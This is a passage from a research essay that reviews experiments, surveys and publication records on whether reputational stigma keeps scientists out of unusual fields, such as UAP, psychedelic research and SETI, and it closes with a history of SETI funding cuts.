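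Still, the paper was about finance, a respectable subject on which readers had reason to trust Smith. To test whether prestige protects researchers who work in odd fields, experimenters would have to vary both the author and the subject. Prestige would protect them only if a famous name narrowed the gap between reviewers' ratings of, say, a cold fusion paper and a finance paper. The name might raise both ratings equally, leaving the gap unchanged, or it might widen the gap if reviewers decided that the laureate had lost his judgement.

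Other experiments on prestige have found effects of different strength. Henry's *Study: Peer Reviewers Swayed by Prestige* describes one in which reviewers for an orthopaedic surgery journal were more likely to recommend a manuscript from distinguished authors than an anonymous one. But *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* reports a preregistered experiment with 4,147 scientists in six disciplines, which found little sign that the standing of an author's country or university affected ratings of abstracts. A field might therefore gain more from a famous researcher than from an affiliation with a famous university, although the experiments differ too much to compare directly.

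Huber and colleagues recommend hiding authors' names from reviewers. This would protect unknown authors but do little for research on a stigmatized subject, because reviewers can recognize the subject from the title.

### Correcting false beliefs about other people

If pluralistic ignorance keeps people out of a field, telling them what their colleagues really think should bring some of them in. The best experiment on this remedy concerns women's employment in Saudi Arabia. For *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in groups of about 30 from the same neighbourhood. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. About three-quarters of the men underestimated how many others in the room had agreed, even though the best guess won a prize.

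The researchers then told a random half of the men the true figure for their group. Each man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Of the men who had heard the figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of those who had not. The whole increase came from men who had underestimated their neighbours' support.

Three to five months later, the team telephoned the men again. In the group that had heard the true figure, 16% reported that their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other men. The shares reporting that their wives had interviewed for one were 6% and 1%. The experiment was too small to detect a change in how many wives had such jobs.

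In a second experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a choice between making calls from home and interviewing people in shopping malls for 20% more pay. Some of them first learned that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. Learning this raised the share who chose the malls from 18% to 33%, and the share who turned up to do the work from 15% to 26%. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* later found similar underestimation among students at a Riyadh university, but it did not test whether correcting the students' estimates changed their behavior.

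A department or funder could copy this method cheaply by surveying researchers anonymously about an odd subject, publishing the result to a random half of its graduate students, and counting how many in each half apply to work on it. But the method can only help if private support is high and people underestimate it. Both conditions held among the men in Riyadh, but they may not hold among researchers in a given field. A disappointing survey could also put people off, as Kuran warned, although the Saudi men who had not underestimated their neighbours' support were no less likely to sign up after learning its true level.

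The wording of the survey would matter too. Bursztyn and colleagues asked whether women should be *allowed* to work. Most astronomers might agree that a colleague should be allowed to look for alien technology and still prefer not to hire her. A student worried about her career needs to know how many astronomers would hire someone who does this research.

### From ratings to careers

Forstmann and Sagioglou's participants were members of the public, who do not sit on hiring committees. Their opinions can affect research through politics and donations, but a psychiatry department might react differently to a colleague's drug use. The reviewers and grant evaluators in the other studies were more like the people who decide researchers' careers, but they gave only scores and recommendations.

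A lower score hurts a researcher's chances more when the funder is more selective. Suppose proposals' scores follow a bell curve and reviewers take a quarter of a standard deviation off any proposal on an odd subject. If a funder accepts half of all ordinary proposals, an odd one of typical quality has a 40% chance instead of 50%. If it accepts one in six, which Boudreau and colleagues give as slightly more than the rate at the US National Institutes of Health, the chance falls from 17% to 11%. The same mild prejudice reduces the applicant's chances by a fifth in the first case and a third in the second.

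None of these experiments assigned researchers to fields and followed their careers. An experimenter can't realistically make one doctoral student study cold fusion and another study batteries. A funder with more good applicants than fellowships in an odd field could choose among them by lottery and compare the winners' later jobs with the losers', but the fellowship money could also affect those jobs. Sending universities fictitious job applications that differ only in the subject of one publication would better isolate the reputational penalty, at least for the first stage of hiring. Neither design would show how many students never apply because they expect a penalty.

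## Surveys and interviews: what researchers say they avoid

Most surveys and interviews about what researchers avoid have been conducted with scientists who already worked on an awkward subject. The main exception concerns UFOs.

### What American professors say about UFOs

In 2022, Marissa Yingling, Charlton Yingling and Bethany Bell emailed 39,984 professors in 14 disciplines at 144 American research universities to ask about unidentified aerial phenomena (UAP), things in the sky that nobody can identify as aircraft or known natural phenomena. *A Civilian Astronomer's Guide to UAP Research* (2024) explains that the name is an attempt to reduce ridicule. About 4% of the professors (1,460) replied.

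Among survey respondents, 36% had some interest in researching UAP, but only 4% had done so, according to Scimex's *Is it time for scientists to look closer at mysterious things in the sky?* (2023). Most were not committed believers. When asked for the most likely explanation, 39% said they didn't know, 21% chose natural events and 13% chose devices of unknown intelligence.

Professors are mildly interested in many subjects they never have time to study, so the gap between 36% and 4% is not necessarily due to fear. To find out whether the gap is larger for UAP, a survey would have to ask the same people about a respectable subject outside their own work, such as the history of aviation, and compare the results.

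In the same survey, 43% of respondents said they would be more likely to do UAP research if a reputable scholar in their discipline did it, which is roughly what Granovetter's threshold model would predict. A larger share, 55%, said they would be more likely to do it if they could secure funding. This is some evidence that stigma is not the main obstacle, although a grant also shows colleagues that somebody took the project seriously.

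Respondents did not have to act on these answers. If both percentages describe the whole sample, at least 19% of respondents had no interest in UAP research but still said that funding would make them more likely to do it. Some may have meant that their chances would rise from zero to slightly above zero.

The low response rate is a more serious problem. The 524 people who expressed an interest are 36% of those who replied but only 1.3% of those invited. If everyone else deleted the email because they found the subject silly, the true figure is close to 1.3%. It is probably somewhere between 1.3% and 36%, and the survey can't narrow it down much. Many recipients apparently thought the email was spam, and one replied, "Tenure might be tricky for you – good luck," according to the University of Virginia's *Despite Stigma, UFO Survey Finds 19% of Academics Say They've Had Strange Sightings*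 (2023).

That remark may have been accurate. In a 2024 follow-up, *Academic freedom and the unknown*, about 28% of respondents said they might vote against a colleague's tenure for doing UAP research, according to Live Science's *The government is very serious about UFOs* (2026). Some of them thought the subject deserved study. The figure is unusually useful because it comes from the people who would impose the penalty, while most surveys ask only about the penalty researchers expect.

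The effect of that 28% depends on the voting rule. Suppose ten professors vote on a candidate whom they would otherwise all support, and each independently has a 28% chance of voting no. The candidate has a 96% chance of getting at least one vote against her. A majority votes against her only about 3% of the time, but if she needs seven votes in favour, she fails about 30% of the time. Real colleagues influence one another, and people who say they "might" vote no may not do it. But if professors who answer questions about UFOs are friendlier to the subject than average, the true share of opponents is higher than 28%.

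Darrell Evans, who wrote the Live Science article and studies UAP himself, thinks fear deters professors more than doubt does. He reports that they feared losing funding, being laughed at by colleagues or having their careers quietly damaged. Some of that fear surely exists. One respondent who had seen two UFOs told the survey team, "I used to tell people, but they thought I was crazy or lying". But the survey is a poor way to compare fear with doubt, because professors who think the subject is nonsense have little reason to respond.

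There are also good reasons to doubt that UAP would make a productive research topic. France's space agency has collected about 5,300 cases since 1977, and only 2% to 3% remain unexplained after analysis. That is at most about 160 cases in half a century, many of them presumably based on eyewitness accounts. *A Civilian Astronomer's Guide to UAP Research* lists poor data, such as fuzzy images, among the main causes of the stigma among scientists. If so, better instruments would improve the subject's reputation more than appeals for open-mindedness. Funding is also scarce. Evans notes that no US federal science agency offers competitive grants for UAP research, so even a professor who didn't fear the stigma would struggle to pay a student.

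### Scientists on a political list

Two better surveys cover HIV prevention and the psychology of sex differences, which are morally or politically taboo subjects. They show how scientists react when a subject threatens their standing, but not how much ridicule deters people, because neither subject is generally considered silly.

The first came after a list of research grants was sent by mistake. In July 2003, Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, proposed cancelling five grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), four of them for research on sexual behaviour. The House of Representatives rejected the proposal by two votes. That October, members of Congress questioned the NIH's director about ten grants. A staff member meant to send him a list of the ten but instead sent one of more than 250 grants, held by 157 researchers, mostly for work on sexual behaviour and drug use.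 A conservative Christian lobbying group later said it had written the longer list. The NIH reviewed every grant on it, judged them all scientifically sound and cancelled none.

Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, interviewed 30 of the researchers involved two to three years after the controversy, then surveyed all 162. Eighty-two (51%) replied. Of these, 71% agreed that the controversy had created a "chilling effect", and 54% said they felt nervous, fearful or paranoid about the political environment.

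The researchers' responses were usually modest. About half (51%) had removed words such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" from the titles and abstracts of later NIH proposals. The researchers said NIH staff often recommended this. One researcher wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". Another 7% had reframed their studies to make them less sensitive, for example by studying married heterosexual couples instead of single people from sexual minorities. More seriously, 17% had dropped a study or decided not to renew one.

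Four people changed their careers. Two took research jobs with guaranteed salaries, one moved to another country and one left academic research. They did so although nobody lost a grant in the controversy, which suggests that people can react strongly to a penalty even if it is never imposed.

Seventeen per cent of the 82 respondents, or 14 people, had dropped a study. Even if none of the researchers who ignored the survey had done so, that would still be 9% of everyone affected. Kempner thinks the sample could be biased in either direction. Three people refused to take part because they feared a subpoena for the data, while eight were enthusiastic about Kempner's study.

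It is harder to know whether the controversy caused the changes, because researchers were explaining their decisions years later, after other grants had started and ended. Kempner says the study cannot demonstrate cause. The researchers' actions also suggest a milder effect than their statements do. A quarter said the affair had made them more likely to look for money outside the NIH, yet 74 of the 82 had already sent the NIH another proposal. In interviews, they explained that only federal grants were large enough for the projects they wanted to run.

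Ten per cent, however, felt proud to be on the list, and a further 37% felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger. Some called it a badge of honour and said it had made them more committed to finishing their work, although they too censored themselves. An attack by political opponents can unite a group in a way that laughter from colleagues probably doesn't, so researchers in unusual fields shouldn't count on this response.

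### What psychology professors believe and what they will say

The second survey compared private opinions with public silence. For *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024) first interviewed 41 scholars to find out which conclusions in their field were taboo. They then asked 4,603 professors at leading universities about ten of these, and 470 answered at least some of the questions. For each conclusion, the professors rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true, how reluctant they would be to share their beliefs about it in a professional setting, and how strongly scholars should be discouraged from testing it. These are some of the average ratings:

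| Conclusion | Belief that it is true | Reluctance to share beliefs | Wish to discourage research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual coercion by men probably evolved because it gave them an advantage | 53 | 50 | 18 |
| Transgender identity is sometimes a product of social influence | 54 | 47 | 11 |
| Academia discriminates against Black people | 59 | 42 | 6 |
| Genes explain at least a tenth of the variation in race differences in intelligence test scores | 29 | 40 | 23 |
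| Workplace diversity often leads to worse performance | 21 | 26 | 9 |

On every topic, the professors' reluctance to speak was much stronger than their desire to stop anyone's research. They also rated the risk of being punished for their own views well above their support for punishing others. They put the risk that being open about their own beliefs would harm their students and colleagues through guilt by association at 41 out of 100. Their support for stigmatizing the students and co-authors of a scholar who offered a genetic or evolutionary explanation for race or sex differences was only 5. They rated their own risk of career-damaging bias at 45, and their support for refusing to hire or promote such a scholar at 15.

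This looks like pluralistic ignorance, a possibility that Clark and colleagues raise but couldn't test because they did not ask professors to guess their colleagues' answers. They also suggest that people may correctly fear a small minority. An average of 15 can include a few professors who would do everything they could to block an appointment, and a job candidate has to worry about those few more than about the average. Publishing the survey would reassure candidates if they have misjudged their colleagues, but not necessarily if they fear a real minority.

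On nine of the ten topics, professors who believed the taboo conclusion were more reluctant to discuss it. On the tenth, discrimination against Black people, those who doubted that it happened were more reluctant. An outsider who judged expert opinion from conferences would therefore overestimate how firmly psychologists reject most of these ideas. The survey may share this bias, since only about one in ten professors replied. Respondents resembled the professors as a whole in age, sex, rank and politics, but may have differed in their willingness to discuss taboos.

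Tenure made almost no difference to self-censorship. On a combined scale, the 312 respondents who probably had tenure rated their self-censorship at 40, and the 107 others rated theirs at 41. The two groups were equally afraid of every consequence, even dismissal. Kempner found no clear difference by tenure either, although in a smaller sample. Tenure protects a professor's salary, but it doesn't protect against attacks on social media, ostracism and insulting labels, which psychologists feared most.

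The two surveys suggest that many tenured professors still feel at risk, at least on morally charged subjects. If they avoid a subject, it is therefore harder to tell whether they fear the consequences or doubt that the subject is worth studying. Ridicule could also deter them, because a full professor can still mind being laughed at.

### Psychedelic researchers and their advisers

Psychedelic research has been strange and taboo, and until recently it was short of money and tightly restricted by law. For *Good Work in a Risky Field*, Call interviewed six psychedelic researchers around 2013, including at least one from each of four American universities then active in the field. They had thought of the work as "career suicide" or a "career killer". One remembered advisers warning that it would ruin a promising career and that nobody respected the subject.

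One interviewee spent almost a year trying to start a study of salvia, one of the few legal psychedelics. Colleagues kept saying they had no objection but other people would. Then one professor agreed to take part, and the research began. Nobody tried to stop it, and people mostly seemed surprised it was happening. Call had a similar experience with the interview project itself, when each classmate found the idea interesting but wondered what the professor would say.

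If those colleagues were being honest, this was a small case of pluralistic ignorance, and one willing professor was enough to end it. But someone who does mind might also say "I don't mind, but the others will" as a polite refusal.

The interviewees described many obstacles besides reputation. They widely agreed that lack of funding was a primary one, and Call could find no government money for the field. One researcher paid two nurses and an emergency medical technician the minimum wage out of his own pocket until a grant arrived two-thirds of the way through the study. Trials needed approval from university ethics boards and two federal agencies, and even a small pilot needed permission. All six interviewees relied on other work as their main occupation. A student who took the advisers' warnings seriously could therefore have been making a sensible financial decision.

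All six also had good mentors and support from people in powerful positions. This suggests that a patron helps, but Call interviewed only people who had got in, and some researchers who gave up may have had patrons too. A couple of interviewees thought the warnings reflected groupthink more than real danger, but they were the people most likely to think so, because they had ignored the warnings and survived.

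The field has since become easier to discuss in public. Call did not even use pseudonyms, because the field was so small that they would not have hidden anyone's identity. By contrast, Aday, Mason and colleagues (2024) put their names to *Psychedelic Research as a Career Path*, a roundtable discussion with early-career researchers. For *History, Hype, and Responsible Psychedelic Medicine*, Barber, Gardner and Carter (2024) interviewed 14 researchers in Australia, the first country to legalize the prescription of psychedelics. One of the three main themes was still the field's emergence from the shadow of the 1960s.

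Psychedelic researchers' own drug use remains a sensitive subject. *Psychedelic researchers' own experiences of psychedelic substances* (Jylkkä and Mustamo, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people doing academic research on psychedelics, 85% of whom had taken a classic psychedelic such as LSD or psilocybin. Of those surveyed, 67% said they could be open about their experience or lack of it with colleagues, 41% in public, and 25% with participants in their studies. About half thought that psychedelic researchers ought to be open about this.

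Their caution fits the experiments in which members of the public thought less of a scientist who had used psychedelics. It may also have a simpler explanation, since possessing these drugs is a crime in many countries. Jylkkä and Mustamo protected respondents' anonymity by not asking where they lived, so they could not compare people under different laws.

The survey results also point to a reason for low entry besides fear. Of the respondents, 72% said that their own psychedelic experiences had sparked their interest in the research, so people who have never taken the drugs may not have thought of studying them. This route into the field also gives outsiders a reason to suspect bias, and 82% of the researchers agreed that personal experience could substantially bias results. Those who had used classic psychedelics more often were more optimistic that the drugs could improve society or answer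 spiritual questions. They were not significantly more optimistic about treating psychiatric conditions, the claim that matters most to medicine. However, 85% of the sample agreed with that claim, which left little room for a difference.

Jylkkä and Mustamo recruited respondents through social media, research organizations and messages to about 350 authors, so the 85% figure could be too high or too low. Drug users may have avoided a survey about illegal drugs, or they may have welcomed the chance to talk about them.

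### The people who never entered

Apart from the UAP survey, all this evidence comes from people already working in the fields being studied. Kempner studied researchers who had won NIH grants, so the sample excludes any graduate student who read about the list and chose a safer topic. In a hypothetical case, advisers warn 100 students away from a field, 90 listen and ten enter it anyway. If all ten do well, interviews with them will suggest that the warnings were unfounded and harmless. The warnings may well have been unfounded, but they kept 90 students out of the field.

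The 90 are hard to find later, because many will have forgotten that they considered the field, and others will remember a better reason than embarrassment for leaving it. It would be easier to ask a whole year's intake of doctoral students, before they choose a subject, which ones they are considering and what worries them about each. The investigators could then see which subjects the students chose, and whether those who had mentioned their reputations were less likely to enter a field than equally interested students who had not.

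A funder could also test whether professors act as they say they would. In the UAP survey, more of them said that money would sway them than said a reputable colleague would. The funder could offer small grants for UAP research to randomly chosen departments, tell some of them that a respected scholar in their discipline had already joined, and compare the number of applications. If the name made little difference, lack of money was probably the bigger barrier. If it doubled the number of applicants, concern about reputation had been keeping out people whom money alone would not attract.

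## Publication, grant and career records

Researchers can't interview every student who quietly avoided a field, but if there were many of them, the field should have fewer papers and grants than it would otherwise have had. It is hard to estimate how many it would have had. Simple counts, such as doctorates on SETI or papers on climate engineering after a well-known 2006 essay by the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen, show whether a field grew but not why.

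Economists and sociologists of science often compare fields affected by an event with unaffected fields, before and after it. Suppose citations to papers in an affected field fall by 10%, while citations to similar papers elsewhere fall by 4% over the same years. The researchers would then attribute a fall of about 6% to the event. That estimate depends on the comparison group, and few events change a field's reputation without also changing what people know about it or its funding.

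### When a nearby paper turns out to be false

In publication records, the event closest to stigma by association is a retraction, in which a journal or an author withdraws a published paper. In *Retractions*, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014) studied 1,104 retracted biomedical papers. For each one, they used the research database PubMed to find papers on the same narrow topic that others had published before the retraction. They compared these with the papers printed immediately before and after each of them in the same journal issue. The method assumes that, without the retraction, citations to both groups would have moved in parallel, as they did in the years before it.

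The retracted papers lost 69% of their citations. Related papers by entirely different authors lost about 6%, and that loss grew for years with no sign of recovery.

Scientists might avoid work related to a discredited paper because they fear for their reputations or because they have learned that the topic is less promising than it looked. Azoulay and colleagues give an example of each. In 2005, Woo-Suk Hwang's team in South Korea claimed to have made stem cells from a cloned human embryo. After the fraud came out, other researchers ignored everything in the paper until a Harvard team showed in 2007 that some of its lesser claims were useful. The physicist Jan Hendrik Schön also faked results, on organic transistors, but later work suggested that his materials could never have done what he said, so researchers were right to abandon that topic.

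To see which explanation is more common, Azoulay and colleagues divided up the retractions and the people citing related work:

| Retractions and citations | Change in citations to related papers |
|---|---|
| Findings still stood | No significant change |
| Findings in doubt | −8.7% |
| Findings invalid | −6.2% |
| Findings invalid because of an honest mistake | No significant change |
| Findings invalid because of deliberate deception | −7.8% |
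| Findings invalid, citations by academics | −5.3% |
| Findings invalid, citations by companies | No significant change |

Azoulay and colleagues see signs of stigma in the last four rows. A false finding is equally useless whether its author lied or made a mistake, yet only deception harmed related work. Companies had noticed the retractions, since they cut their citations to the retracted papers by about 73%, as academics did. If the topics had become less promising, companies should have lost interest in the related papers too, but they did not. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that academics worry more about what other academics think of them. Companies' focus on applied research doesn't fully explain the gap, because it remains among papers that no patent had cited.

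But a reader who learns that one scientist faked data may reasonably wonder who else in the field did. Most of the retractions in the first row of the table were for plagiarism or for publishing the same paper twice, and related work didn't suffer. This also counts against a pure fear of association, because if scientists shunned any topic touched by scandal, plagiarism should have done some damage. The pattern fits distrust of nearby findings at least as well as it fits stigma, and Azoulay and colleagues accept that they can't fully separate the two.

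The team also looked at entry, since citations measure attention. They compared the fields around 565 papers with invalid findings to the fields around 1,076 papers from the same journal issues. Relative to the comparison fields, the number of new papers fell by 27% after a retraction, the number of NIH grants fell by 68%, and the money from those grants fell by 74%.

These figures may exaggerate how many people stayed away. Researchers whose work was retracted would probably have written some of the missing papers. First authors, who are often students or postdocs, were less likely to publish in the field again than the heads of their laboratories. The team also counted a grant only if it led to a paper in the field within three years, so a drop in papers would reduce measured funding even if no funder had changed its mind. If the fall in funding is real, some researchers may have left because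 they couldn't get grants, even if they didn't mind the association themselves.

### Which authors take the blame

Retractions can also reduce citations to the authors' other papers. Clancy's *Does Science Self-Correct?* describes a 2019 study by Jin, Jones, Lu and Uzzi that compared more and less eminent members of teams that had a paper retracted. The most eminent 10% of authors lost essentially no citations to their other papers, while the remaining 90% lost a significant number.

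Hollander's theory predicts that a bad paper will do less harm to a researcher with a long record of good ones. Bayes' rule predicts the same, because one bad paper is weak evidence against such a researcher. Under either explanation, students have a reason to be wary of fields where striking results often fail to hold up, even if nobody ridicules those fields.

### The cost of being new

An unusual choice can also hurt researchers when the subject carries no stigma. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, used about 6.5 million abstracts to map biomedical chemistry as a network, linking two chemicals if they had appeared in the same article. From 1983 to 2008, about 86% of the links in new articles repeated known ones. Another 12% joined two known chemicals for the first time, and 2% involved a new chemical. These shares barely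 changed, even though the number of untried pairs grew from 22 to 188 times the number of known pairs.

Once published, bolder articles received more citations on average. Articles with only known links received 8.4, those with a new link 11.0, and those with a new chemical 12.9. A scientist trying to maximize citations would therefore do at least as well looking for new links if such projects reach publication at least 76% as often as conventional ones, or for new chemicals if they do so at least 65% as often. For example, if 90% of conventional projects are published, 68% of projects on new links would have to be published to be worth the risk.

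Foster and colleagues doubt that risky projects succeed this often, and conclude that citations alone don't justify the risk. Their view of the success rate is a guess, because failed projects leave no articles to count. They think scientists who take the risk anyway are hoping for exceptional recognition. Winners of 137 scientific prizes published more new links and new chemicals than typical authors, but comparing published articles can't establish that taking risks won them the prizes.

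The rewards for novelty also come late. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan followed more than a million articles from 2001 for 14 years, according to their summary on VoxEU. They called an article novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier article had combined. They compared novel articles with others in the same field, adjusting for number of authors, number of references and international collaboration. The most novel articles had 40% higher odds of being among the 1% most cited in their field, a chance of roughly 1.4% instead of 1%.

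Highly novel articles, however, were less likely than ordinary ones to be among the most cited over periods of less than three years, and pulled ahead only from the fourth year. Moderately novel articles took at least nine years to gain a significant advantage. Highly novel articles also appeared in journals with 18% lower impact factors, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. Their success came from citations in other fields, and they were no more likely than ordinary articles to be among the most cited in their own field.

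A postdoc on a three-year contract may therefore need a new job before anyone notices her best work. A committee in her own discipline that counts recent citations would undervalue her, whatever it thought of her subject. Both studies suggest that ambitious young researchers would have reasons to avoid unusual fields even if those fields had excellent reputations, though neither study measures stigma.

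### Who enters after a leading scientist dies

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines whether eminent scientists keep other people out of their fields. It compares the narrow fields of 452 leading life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, while still active and at an average age of 61, with matched fields whose leading scientists were still alive. The method works if the timing of a death is unrelated to where the field was already heading, which is most plausible for the 41% who died suddenly. The main results also held for that group alone.

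Relative to the comparison fields, the dead scientist's collaborators published 21% fewer papers in the field, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the field before. The number of papers by non-collaborators that reached the most-cited 1% rose by 38%.

Few of the 452 dead scientists could have blocked rivals directly. In the five years before their deaths, only three had sat on NIH grant review panels and only three had edited journals. After the deaths, papers by non-collaborators rose by 13% in the fields of the more heavily cited half of the scientists, but by a statistically insignificant 4% in the fields of the other half. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the prospect of challenging a luminary was enough to deter outsiders. They also found some evidence, though only correlational, that surviving collaborators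 could keep outsiders away through their control of funding.

Outsiders may have stayed away because they expected the field's star to make the best discoveries first. That reluctance isn't stigma, because having a star doesn't make a field disreputable. Still, the result complicates the case for recruiting a famous scientist to an unusual field. Such a person might attract the first recruits, as the professors' answers about UAP suggest, but later discourage outsiders with different ideas. Several respected recruits might therefore be better for a field than a single dominant one.

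### Paying scientists to take risks

In 1980, NIH reviewers advised the geneticist Mario Capecchi to drop a project on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it had almost no chance of working. He put most of his effort into it anyway. Four years later, the reviewers of his next application wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice," and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso tell this story in *Incentives and Creativity* (2009) and ask whether a more forgiving funder would encourage more scientists to take such risks.

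The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a non-profit research organization, funds individual scientists, whereas the NIH mostly funds specified projects. HHMI usually appointed investigators for an initial five years and gave those it did not renew two more years of funding. Its first review was also lenient, in that a scientist's output over the previous term had no significant effect on the chance of renewal, though it did at the second review.

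The team compared 69 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 348 winners of early-career prizes, giving more weight to prizewinners whose records resembled those of the HHMI scientists. They estimate that an HHMI appointment increased a scientist's publications by 39% and publications in the most-cited 1% by 96%. The groups' records began to diverge only after four or five years. The HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment, as one would expect if they were taking more risks.

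HHMI may have been good at spotting people who were about to succeed, but this wouldn't easily explain the extra failures. Money is harder to rule out, because HHMI's research budgets were generous and its scientists published no more papers per dollar than NIH grantees. When HHMI scientists applied to the NIH, reviewers gave their proposals worse scores than those of the prizewinners. Their ideas may have been too adventurous for the reviewers, or they may have put less effort into applications they didn't need.

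This study is about fear of failure, and none of the scientists worked on a subject their colleagues found ridiculous. Long appointments should also protect someone in a stigmatized field, who could then work for years without needing her colleagues' approval. But HHMI chose people who were already among the most successful biologists of their generation, and the same terms might help a beginner less.

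### The price of changing direction

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to change what scientists work on. The NIH sometimes invites applications on a topic it wants to encourage, and Myers examined how scientists' decisions to apply depended on the money available and on how close the topic was to their earlier work.

Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes the abstract of an earlier draft, which put the cost of moving a scientist by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", at an extra $1 million a year, a quadrupling of funds. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that scientists responded to money, but much less than to a topic's similarity to their own work. Being among the 1% of scientists whose work was closest to the topic had about 100 times the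 effect of being at the 80th percentile.

These were biomedical topics that a government agency was openly promoting, so stigma is an unlikely reason for the high price. Scientists who switch topics would have to leave behind skills, equipment and half-finished projects. They may also face a "pivot penalty", the subject of a 2025 *Nature* article by Hill, Yin and colleagues cited in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025). Some of the professors who said that funding would make them more likely to study UAP may therefore have been thinking of far larger grants than anyone is likely to offer.

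A funder could estimate the additional cost of a bad reputation by offering the same funding for an odd topic and for a respectable one equally far from the applicants' past work. If fewer people applied to study the odd topic, the funder could raise its offer for that topic until both drew equal numbers of applicants. The extra money would be the price of overcoming stigma and doubt together, and an anonymous survey of the scientists who had not applied might help separate the two.

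Myers's published paper is more encouraging about such spending because more productive scientists tend to pursue the targeted grants, which may more than make up for the extra cost. Recruiting students should also be cheaper, since they have less past work to abandon. A funder could pay 20 students $50,000 a year each to start in a new field for what Myers's draft estimated it would cost to redirect one established scientist slightly.

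## Case history: the search for extraterrestrial intelligence

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) had a respectable start. In 1959, the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison argued in *Nature* that radio telescopes could pick up signals from other civilizations, and in 1960 the astronomer Frank Drake spent two months listening to two nearby stars. Within a few years, other scientists had proposed looking for laser signals, waste heat from alien technology, and alien probes in the solar system. According to Wright's *Searches for Technosignatures* (2019), many of these ideas were still essentially untried nearly 60 years later.

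### How a joke became a funding rule

In 1974, a small team at NASA's Ames Research Center in California received its first funding for SETI, $140,000. John Billingham, the physician who ran the programme, recalls in NASA's *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication* (2015) that most scientists still saw the subject as a novelty outside respectable norms. He responded by holding workshops for eminent scientists, including Morrison and the Nobel laureates Joshua Lederberg and Charles Townes. The participants concluded that a serious search could begin at modest cost.

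Project Cyclops, a NASA study, described an array of radio telescopes that could grow to 1,000 dishes and cost up to $10 billion. The search for extraterrestrial intelligence could have started with one dish and a few million dollars, but many readers saw the picture of the full array and its price, and assumed that nothing smaller would work.

In 1978, Senator William Proxmire gave NASA's SETI programme a Golden Fleece, his mock award for wasting public money. According to NASA's figures, the programme's budget still rose from $130,000 in the 1978 fiscal year, which began before the award, to $1.9 million in 1981. It fell to zero only in 1982, after Proxmire got an amendment through Congress. These figures don't support Billingham's recollection that funding suffered because of the award, or Wright's claim that the award ended the programme.

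SETI regained its funding a year later. NASA managers and leading scientists put it into the next budget request, and the astronomer Carl Sagan persuaded Proxmire that the research was sound. Sagan also organized a petition for a worldwide search, which *Science* published at the end of October 1982 with the signatures of 70 scientists, including seven Nobel laureates. The new fiscal year had already begun by then, so Sagan's conversation with Proxmire probably did more than the petition to restore the budget.

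Astronomers' official reviews of research priorities endorsed SETI in 1982 and 1991, but some members of Congress kept ridiculing it. In 1990, Congressman Silvio Conte said there was no need to spend millions looking for evidence of aliens when 75 cents would buy a supermarket tabloid. In Veggeberg's *NASA Search for Extraterrestrials Faces Uncertain Funding Future*, congressional staff said that politicians could easily get their names in print by taking cheap shots at the programme. NASA nevertheless began a ten-year, $100 million search on 12 October 1992. Congress had ordered it renamed, and it now had a duller title, the High Resolution Microwave Survey.

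Senator Richard Bryan ended the survey within a year. At a budget hearing, he told NASA's head that something in the budget "doesn't pass the smell test", according to KQED. On 22 September 1993, the Senate passed his last-minute amendment to cancel the survey, and Bryan said he hoped this would end "Martian-hunting season at the taxpayer's expense". The survey was a search for radio signals from other stars and did not involve Mars. NASA's researchers had tried for over a year to meet him, without success.

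The amendment covered only one year's budget, but Bryan also let NASA know that putting SETI in a future budget would endanger the whole agency's funding, according to Wright. The astronomer Jill Tarter, who had led the science at one of the survey's two NASA centres, told the journalist Nadia Drake in *An interview with alien hunter Jill Tarter* that SETI became "the four-letter S-word" at NASA headquarters. The National Science Foundation (NSF) also explicitly banned SETI in its call for proposals, until Tarter and her colleagues got the ban removed with a congressman's help. Wright (2018) points out in *SETI is Part of Astrobiology* that NASA's calls for proposals for 2015, 2016 and 2017, well over a decade after Bryan left the Senate, mentioned SETI only to exclude it.

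### Nine grants and five doctorates

Wright found only nine federal grants for actual searches between the 1993 cut and 2019, four from NASA and five from the NSF. They totaled $4.7 million, less than 40% of what NASA had spent on SETI in 1992. From 2001, when the first of these grants began, federal spending averaged about $260,000 a year, enough to employ one or two people. Wright says most SETI researchers were effectively "hobbyists" who wrote papers in their spare time about searches they couldn't afford to run.

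By 2019, only five people in the United States had earned a doctorate in the physical sciences with SETI as its main subject, and two of them were still astronomers.

Both counts have since grown. Vice's *NASA Is Quietly Funding a Hunt for Alien Megastructures* reports four NASA grants for work on technosignatures since the end of 2019. In January 2025, researchers at Penn State won another, worth $480,000, to look for radio and laser signals, according to the PSETI Center (2025). These bring the total since 1993 to at least 14 federal grants, although at least one of the new ones funds research into what to look for, rather than a search.

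At least one more person, Sofia Sheikh, has earned a doctorate. She had planned to write hers on SETI, and she finished at Penn State in 2021 and won an NSF fellowship to work at the SETI Institute, a research non-profit in California, according to Penn State's *Graduate alumna awarded NSF MPS-Ascend Fellowship to work at the SETI Institute*. That brings the total to at least six by Wright's definition. Scientific American's *Space Alien Research Could Get Its First Grad Program* had already counted seven before she finished, apparently using a looser definition. Both totals are very small for a field that began around 1960.

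### What private money did

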